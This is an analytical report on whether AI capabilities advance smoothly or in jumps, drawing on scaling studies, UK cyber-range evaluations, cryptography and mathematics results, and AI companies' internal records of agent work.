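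Random variation between training runs can make gradual change look sudden. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. As size increased, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped once the successful group became larger than the other. The two groups were still visible under a continuous measure of error.

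A company that trains only one large model at each size would see such a skill jump, but could not tell how much of the jump's timing was luck. The average score across thousands of skills could still rise smoothly, because the individual jumps would happen at different times. This may be why pretraining loss usually falls smoothly even though particular abilities appear abruptly. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models, so how often this happens at the frontier is unknown.

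Reinforcement learning can produce even sharper jumps. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a newly invented programming language for a puzzle about sorting robots, so no model could have seen solutions before. A four-billion-parameter model could not solve a single problem in 128 attempts. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed because the model never produced one. The researchers then gave partial credit for a while before going back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps the model solved less than 1% of the problems, and then it quickly reached nearly 100%. The plateau may have hidden some partial progress, but the model learned to solve a kind of problem it had never solved before.

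Whether a model improves smoothly or in jumps seems to depend on the range of difficulty in its training problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on easier problems can prepare the model for slightly harder ones. Progress is smooth when difficulty increases in small steps, but if there are large gaps, the model stalls at each one and then improves suddenly. Experiments on multiplying longer and longer numbers showed the same pattern. Developers whose training problems cover the full range of difficulty should therefore see fewer jumps, though they may not have such a range for a completely new kind of task.

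New methods are a third cause of sudden jumps. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four when it had to answer directly, while R1, a version trained to reason at length, managed more than 100. If every addition had the same, independent chance of error, that chance must have fallen at least 24-fold, which would be a large gain even on a score that gives partial credit. Part of the gain came from letting the model write out its working, which also helped models without the special training. GPT-5 reached 2,176 additions and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432, so models released within months of each other could differ fivefold on a task that looks simple.

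### Predicting gains in advance

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses hope that researchers will find levels of pretraining loss at which particular abilities tend to appear. Knowing these levels would help developers forecast sudden gains, but only in abilities that come from pretraining, since reinforcement learning can add new abilities while pretraining loss stays the same.

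For reinforcement learning, the best results so far concern average scores. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-curve to a model's success rate on mathematics problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

C is the amount of computing power, R₀ the starting score, A the highest score the model can reach, C_mid the amount of computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time and extrapolated to 100,000 closely matched the model's actual scores. A second, larger model also followed its curve from 16,000 hours to 45,000.

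Other researchers have found limits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that extrapolations in mathematics are very reliable up to twice the computing power, but those in coding and planning vary more. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no such scaling laws exist for arbitrary training environments.

A factor of two is also small compared with how much companies increase compute between models. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1. Each curve also describes only one training method. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Nobody could have predicted that gain from the earlier curve, and if a competitor made the same discovery privately, its models would seem to improve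 suddenly.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a model would become able to continue a sequence that had occurred earlier in the text. This ability depends on a component that attends to the previous token and forms first. In 30 tiny models, the ability appeared about 975 training steps after the component, a warning of roughly 15% of the training run. Without changing the rule for predicting the ability from the component, Howe then tested it on 20 new runs, ten with a wider model and ten with a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted range in 19 of them. A rule based on training loss gave only about 50 steps' warning, after the jump had already begun.

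Howe also looked for cases where the rule fails. In a language where the early component was useful for another purpose, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability could not develop. The false alarms stopped when Howe also required early traces of the copying behaviour itself. Halving the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the delay, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one.

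The experiments show that there can be measurable signs before an ability suddenly appears. But Howe knew which ability to look for and which component it depended on. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the abilities that worry security planners, and Howe did not test the method on frontier models.

### When the whole task has to work

A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still change what people do with a model, because many jobs are all-or-nothing too. Liu and colleagues scored the same runs by individual goals met and by tasks completed in full. On finance tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met 94% of the goals in the smallest tasks and 86% in the largest, but the share of tasks it completed in full fell from 67% to zero. A person who wanted a rough draft to work from might hardly notice the difference, but a company that wanted the work done without help would have no use for the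 model on the largest tasks.

The decision to hand over a task can also flip at a definite point. Suppose that a success saves a person eight hours, checking the result takes one hour, and a failure costs another 24 hours to put right. If p is the chance of success, handing over the task saves time on average when

8p > 1 + 24(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 78%. On a ten-step task, a reliability of 97% per step gives 74% success and 98% gives 82%. One percentage point per step is then enough to make the model worth using. Companies with similar costs would reach that point at about the same time, so use could spread quickly after a small improvement. If costs vary widely, adoption would be more gradual.

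The threshold is much lower if failures are harmless and successes are easy to recognise, as with a mathematical proof that software can check or an attempt to break into a network. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. It could therefore become useful while its average score is still close to zero.

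A model's attempts at the same task are not independent, so repetition helps less than this, and it doesn't help at all if the task is beyond the model. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when a model repeated one of METR's tasks, all its runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases. Independent runs would have agreed in only about 60%.

Work in which failure would do serious damage requires much higher reliability. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the 99% horizon is only 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 23 minutes. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take another 22 months to reach 27 hours. These figures are rough, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) acknowledges that METR had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even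 at 95%. They suggest that a single steady trend could make attacks or proofs possible almost two years before it made models dependable enough to do equally long work unsupervised.

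## Reported jumps in network attack tests, cryptography and mathematics

Several reports from 2026 describe AI systems doing things that no earlier system had done, such as taking over a simulated company network unaided or settling an old mathematical conjecture. Such a report is good evidence of a jump only if it also includes what the best earlier model could do, the time between the two models, and the result expected from the earlier trend. The UK's tests of hacking ability come closest to providing all three.

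### The first simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests frontier models before and after release. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network with weak defences and an entry route that AISI left open on purpose. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours.

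In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about two months older and had never finished, but it completed an average of 16 steps, half of the attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22. The rate of full solutions therefore rose from zero to 30%, while the average number of steps rose by about 40%. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, points out that individual runs varied widely. The best Opus 4.6 run reached 22 steps, the same as Mythos Preview's average.

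AISI soon got access to a newer version of Mythos Preview and tested it on both ranges AISI had at the time. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | none |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

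Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. A model with a true success rate of 45% would get three or fewer successes in about a quarter of such tests, and six or more about as often. The doubling in the first column could therefore be luck, though the newer version also did better on other tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a later version of the same model can noticeably change estimates of the frontier. Anyone who dates progress by model names would miss such changes.

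Bowley doubted that the April result mattered much in practice. At 3 successes in 10 runs, a completed attack would cost roughly $2,900–3,500, while a human expert could do the job in 14 hours for $1,750–2,625. With AISI's estimate of 20 hours, the expert would cost $2,500–3,800, about the same as the model. If runs of the newer version cost the same as before, its higher success rate would halve the cost of a completed attack.

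### Whether Mythos Preview was a step change

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it called the model a leap in finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. It considered the model dangerous enough to start Project Glasswing, a programme worth over $100 million in which selected organisations used the model to secure important software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many of the same tests, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

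Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index, in the same way as the ECI. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Sceptics had some reason to doubt the gap between the two models, since some published comparisons used the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others relied on benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated. The difference became clear only on newer benchmarks, such as ExploitBench.

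These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known vulnerability. No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find new ones, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Either a jump in ability or a jump in spending would produce such a rise, and Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

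Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting vulnerabilities, but that its advantage in finding them is unclear. That advantage may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which vulnerabilities matter, which would still save people a lot of checking.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that the cybersecurity performance of recent models in general is in line with long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. It cites a largely correct forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. The forecast's success is good evidence that programming ability was predictable, but much weaker evidence about hacking. A benchmark with scores near 90% also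 has little room left to show a jump.

GPT-5.5's results weaken the case for a one-off leap. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. Models from two companies rose above the trend in the same spring, with Mythos Preview somewhat further ahead, as one would expect if the trend had become steeper. AISI considered it unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. Results from later models were better evidence on this question.

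### Zero Energy

In April AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It then built harder ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI did not plant a way in.

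The results came out on 1 December 2026 in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the computing infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. On the same day, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

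The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately, which would show how much the error helped.

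If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same conditions, none of this explains the difference between the models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, then GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task and time horizons double at METR's latest rate, going from 10% to 90% success takes about 16 months. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 100% in about four months.

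The result could have several explanations besides a jump in overall ability. The risk of failure may be concentrated at one hard obstacle, so that getting past it makes the rest of the attack possible. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Sol is also now the name of OpenAI's cheaper line of models, so the comparison may partly be between models of different sizes.

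On shorter tasks the difference was much smaller. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by an AI security company, compares the same two generations:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Small gains on single tasks can produce a big change on a long attack, so the first two rows are compatible with the Zero Energy result. The third row matters for how far that result carries over to real companies, because the new model was no better at evading detection, a skill that a network without active defenders hardly tests. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and AISI's range was better protected than its predecessors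 but not as well as it could have been.

The newest models already score 100% on the range, but time and cost can still show progress. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the median time fell by almost two thirds and the median cost by about 60%. A later model that solved Zero Energy in an hour for $10 would be a measurable advance.

### Whether the results fit the institute's trend

AISI estimates a time horizon for hacking from a separate set of shorter, self-contained tasks. It uses a success rate of 80% and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models are comparable. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

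It is hard to tell how far the models exceeded them, because the tasks were too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. With so few failures, the data put almost no upper limit on either model's horizon. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

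Other researchers had found a slower trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that used METR's method and ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models of February 2026 had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours. From that starting point, a doubling time of 5.7 months predicts a horizon of about nine hours in mid-November, while AISI's 4.7 months predicts 12 hours and its older figure of 8 months predicts seven. A model with a 12-hour horizon at that time would therefore be on schedule under AISI's newer figure but six months early under its older one.

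AISI doesn't use the ranges to fit its trend, so Zero Energy isn't on the chart, but a rough comparison is possible. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that would grow to about two hours by mid-November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which suggests that its horizon is at least as long as a human expert would need to complete Zero Energy. AISI hasn't quantified the range's difficulty, but calls it significantly harder than The Last Ones. If an expert would need even 20 hours, the model's horizon would be ten times the predicted one, or about 16 months ahead of the trend.

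That figure is probably too high. The setup error shortened the task, and AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, 40 times the limit used for the trend. If the larger budget alone made horizons four times as long, the lead would shrink to a little over six months. The results therefore look well above the February trend, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

These results could reflect a steeper trend rather than a one-off jump. AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. An isolated jump would have required only one revision, so the series is consistent with a steeper trend than the one AISI fitted in February. However, even after those revisions, AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did.

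### An attack on a signature scheme

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard, and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the cryptography site PostQuantum.com.

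Breaking a scheme with 128-bit strength takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. Halving the strength to 64 bits reduces the work to about 2⁶⁴ operations, a factor of 18 billion billion. No system in use depended on HAWK, so the attack did no immediate damage.

The case has no baseline for judging whether capabilities jumped. Two years of review by many people show that the weakness was hard for humans to find, but not whether Opus 4.6 would have found it with the same researcher and $100,000 to spend. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the AI as having helped, and it is hard to tell how much of the discovery was due to the model alone.

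Anthropic published a second result on the same day, an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encryption. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), from a blog on cryptographic engineering, describes the two results as very different in quality. Two successes of unequal quality in different areas aren't enough to establish a trend. Testing a second model on the same problems with the same budget would be a first step toward establishing one.

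### Mathematics and the number of attempts

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. In November AI also helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

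Nobody can say how close earlier models came to solving most famous problems, because a nearly complete proof gets no credit. OpenAI's release of 6 October is more informative because we know roughly how many problems the model attempted. Retraction Watch reported that the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

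The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems and solved fewer than that. This is an extraordinary output, even though the model made no progress on about 91% of them. The share depends on which problems OpenAI chose. It would presumably have been much lower on a list of only the most famous problems, and it might have been higher on a list of obscure ones that few people had tried. OpenAI could turn the 9% into a measure of progress by giving the same 4,000 problems to an older model and to the next one. Outsiders can't tell from the release whether an older model would have made progress on 8% of the problems or 0.1%.

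Benchmarks no longer help much in tracking progress in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, so the benchmark is close to saturation.

One mathematical record does have a history on a numerical scale. It is the highest known rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich the curve's set of rational solutions is. The record rose from 28 in 2006 to 29 in 2024. According to Quanta Magazine, searches assisted by AI then raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026. As with the vulnerabilities found under Project Glasswing, greater effort could produce such a sharp acceleration without greater AI ability. The searches relied on a technique from 2006, and many more people may have been searching.

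### Forecasters level with professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. Unlike most of the other cases, this comparison is repeated over time against the same kind of opponent. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring, and about 20 points a year before that.

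Closing a 20-point gap in a year is fast, but these figures don't show how it closed. If the AI team had kept gaining at the same rate, it would have been about seven points ahead by the summer, but the two teams stayed level. Progress may have slowed because some events are unpredictable for everybody, which leaves fewer points to gain near the top. Or luck may have slightly raised the spring result and lowered the summer one.

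On the same platform, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September, a contest that no AI had won before. The comparison between teams supports the conclusion that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters, although the Cup result alone would suggest that it had overtaken them.

### What a striking case can establish

One verified success proves that a system has reached a given level. A counterexample, for instance, refutes a conjecture however many earlier attempts failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which implies with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 78% under AISI's conditions. That may be enough for someone defending a network to act on.

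Measuring a rate of growth requires at least two measurements on the same scale under the same conditions, which the ranges don't yet provide across the whole year. AISI's published results for The Last Ones and Zero Energy have no model in common, so the two scales can't be linked the way shared models link the benchmarks in the ECI. Running Mythos Preview on Zero Energy would link them, and would also show whether the advance came in the spring or the autumn.

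Striking cases also mislead because public attention goes to the best results. Suppose a new model takes 20 tests and its average result is exactly on trend, but its results scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of three months. Its best result will typically be about five and a half months ahead. If that result makes the news, readers see a jump that didn't happen. The same thing happens with repeated runs of a single test. Headlines about Zero Energy reported a time of five hours. That run, the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12, cost about $50. The median run took three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

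Failures rarely get as much attention as successes. The unchanged score on evasion and the single minor vulnerability in curl belong in the record of 2026 as much as the Zero Energy results do, but neither would make anyone revise a forecast upwards. Fixing a list of tests in advance, predicting each result and counting every attempt would remove most of this bias. AISI's surprise at the Zero Energy results deserves some weight because the institute chose the test before it knew the result and expected the models to fail.

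## Records of AI at real work

A test measures how a model does on tasks that researchers chose in advance, usually ones that software can score. AI companies also have records of what agents do in ordinary work, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains why outsiders need such records. Current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. A high score also doesn't show how much time people save once they have fitted the model into their existing work. The paper recommends using several measures together, including how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes on capital, because no single measure tracks automation perfectly.

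### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has published the most detailed records. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined sessions in which its own researchers had handed tasks to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated they would have taken a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

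OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures can be converted into rough time horizons. On a success curve of typical steepness, the odds of success are about equal to the horizon divided by the length of the task. If the typical task is in the middle of its band, at 2.8 or 5.7 hours, both March figures give a horizon of about 51 minutes, and the October figures give 2.4 and 3.0 hours. On these estimates, the horizon doubled every four to five months, a little slower than METR's latest 3.6 months but faster than the old seven-month trend.

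Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because an intern can ask for help and the 35% counts only tasks that agents finished without any.

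Records of activity are easier to collect than success rates but harder to interpret. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth over $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. This fourfold rise in about two months is much faster than any measured growth in capability. EconoTimes notes that part of the increase may reflect a move to more expensive models. Each researcher also ran more experiments, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too.

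Other signs of change don't depend on a classifier. OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where they helped researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main technical support channel also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Agents seem to have taken over much of this troubleshooting, whatever their exact success rate, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of their output.

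The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". The researchers said that the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

In a survey of 101 people for the same report, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents. This implies they expect the remaining 60% to do at least as much with agents as the full team would without them, a speed-up of about 1.7 times per person. If agents made everyone ten times as fast, as Cotra estimated for Anthropic, respondents could sensibly give up as much as 90%. Their answer may be lower because the two companies differ, or because people are reluctant to trade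 away colleagues even in a survey.

### Changes in what people delegate

The success rates in these records depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due only to better models.

Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference coding tasks. If researchers go from delegating one monitoring task for every three coding tasks to delegating equal numbers, the overall success rate rises from 38.5% to 52%, although the agents are no better at either. Grouping tasks by length doesn't solve the problem, because the two kinds can take a person equally long.

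The bias can also go the other way. As people come to trust agents, they may give them harder work, which lowers the success rate even as the models improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found signs of this among Codex users outside OpenAI, where the share of individual users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Longer requests would not affect the success rate for tasks of two to four hours, but if people also choose harder tasks of the same length, OpenAI's figures understate the improvement.

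Nobody can tell from the published figures which bias is larger. OpenAI could find out by keeping a sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March and giving each new model those tasks with the same files and instructions. This would turn part of the record into a benchmark of tasks from real work.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes may introduce another bias. A program that crashes has failed, but it may take months to learn whether a research plan was good. The remaining tasks are therefore probably easier to check than the researchers' work as a whole, and agents tend to do better on tasks that are easier to check.

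### Research led by Claude

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The Rundown AI reports that the share of work Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

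The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could exaggerate the change because the definition of "led" has a cut-off. If Claude did 45% of a typical task in February and 55% in August, many tasks would have moved from "assisted" to "led" after a modest improvement. A chart of the average share of each task that Claude completed would show how much of the rise came from tasks crossing the cut-off.

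Claude leading 26% of the work also has a limited effect on speed. If the weights reflect the time people would need, and the tasks Claude leads now take people no time, Anthropic's staff would do the same work 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. AI assistance with the other 74% would increase their speed further. To work ten times as fast, people would have to save 90% of their time across all tasks.

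The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed Anthropic's openness but objected to reading the chart as a sign of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's scale has a higher level of automation, level 5, which he takes to mean full autonomy on a task, and the share at that level was still 0%. He argues that automating tasks isn't the same as automating the whole process, and that automating the process need not speed up progress. Many software teams now have AI write almost all their code, but they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, leaving people with the essential work between tasks that is hard to specify.

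Narayanan admits that software engineering is a precedent, not a guarantee. The index can't settle the question because it measures who does the work, not how fast the models improve. METR's assessment of Anthropic examined the pace of improvement directly and found faster progress, but most of its best evidence is redacted.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do. An agent succeeds on a project if its result is judged at least as good as the professional's, so work that is nearly good enough counts as a failure. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In Anthropic's results of 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

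The all-or-nothing rule makes the underlying improvement look more abrupt than it was, but it was still fast. If the odds of success on these projects had doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons have, a 2.5% success rate would have grown to about 24% in 13 months. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored slightly below that, and Fable 5.2 scored well above it. By this measure, AI's success at useful work has grown about as fast as METR's time horizons.

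Freelance projects, like METR's tasks, need instructions that contain most of what the worker has to know, because the client is explaining the project to a stranger. Employees do much of their work without such instructions, because they already know the project, its history and what their colleagues want. A model could therefore do well on the Remote Labor Index and still struggle with an employee's ordinary tasks.

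### Epoch AI's own work

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they would expect of an employee, and no model met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index, so someone using the index to choose a model for this kind of work would have expected no difference.

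The result depends on who the AI is compared with. Two Claude models matched a contractor in analysing a data centre. This is consistent with METR's finding of a large gap between contractors and experienced staff working on its own code.

In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If AI graders share this preference, the companies' records could overstate how well agents did, because OpenAI's success rates come from an AI classifier and Anthropic's index relies partly on Claude's ratings. OpenAI reduces the risk by counting only tasks where the classifier finds evidence of the actual outcome.

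### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Ramez Naam argues that the companies' records contradict influential charts of AI progress. His calculation starts with a model's ECI score and uses the relationship between ECI scores and METR's time horizons to estimate the horizon that METR would measure. Naam then divides this by the horizon he finds in data from inside the companies, at 80% success. For Google, the data came with the release of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Naam gives these ratios:

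| Compared with the internal horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-based estimate for matching models | 33 times | 41 times |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Benchmark-based estimate for the frontier on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

The estimate for the frontier is 26.7 hours, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than one would expect from extrapolating METR's chart or from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they made their models, but says they should update them now.

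Both of these conclusions depend heavily on the choice of 80%. Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two bands, with the steepness free to vary, gives an 80% horizon that barely grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The October figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The 50% horizon rose 2.6 times over the same period, from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes.

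The gap is also smaller at 50%, where the best public models METR measured reach up to 27 hours, about ten times OpenAI's internal figure. Both gaps are real features of the data, but the one at 80% matters more for deciding whether AI can work unsupervised.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Naam's ratios are based on an hour of human work meaning the same thing in both sources. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are based on its own researchers, they would count the same task as shorter, by a factor of 5 to 18 if the difference is as large as in METR's own code. Correcting for this would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold, and could eliminate the tenfold gap at 50%. This correction may be too large, because OpenAI has not said exactly what kind of person its estimates are based on.

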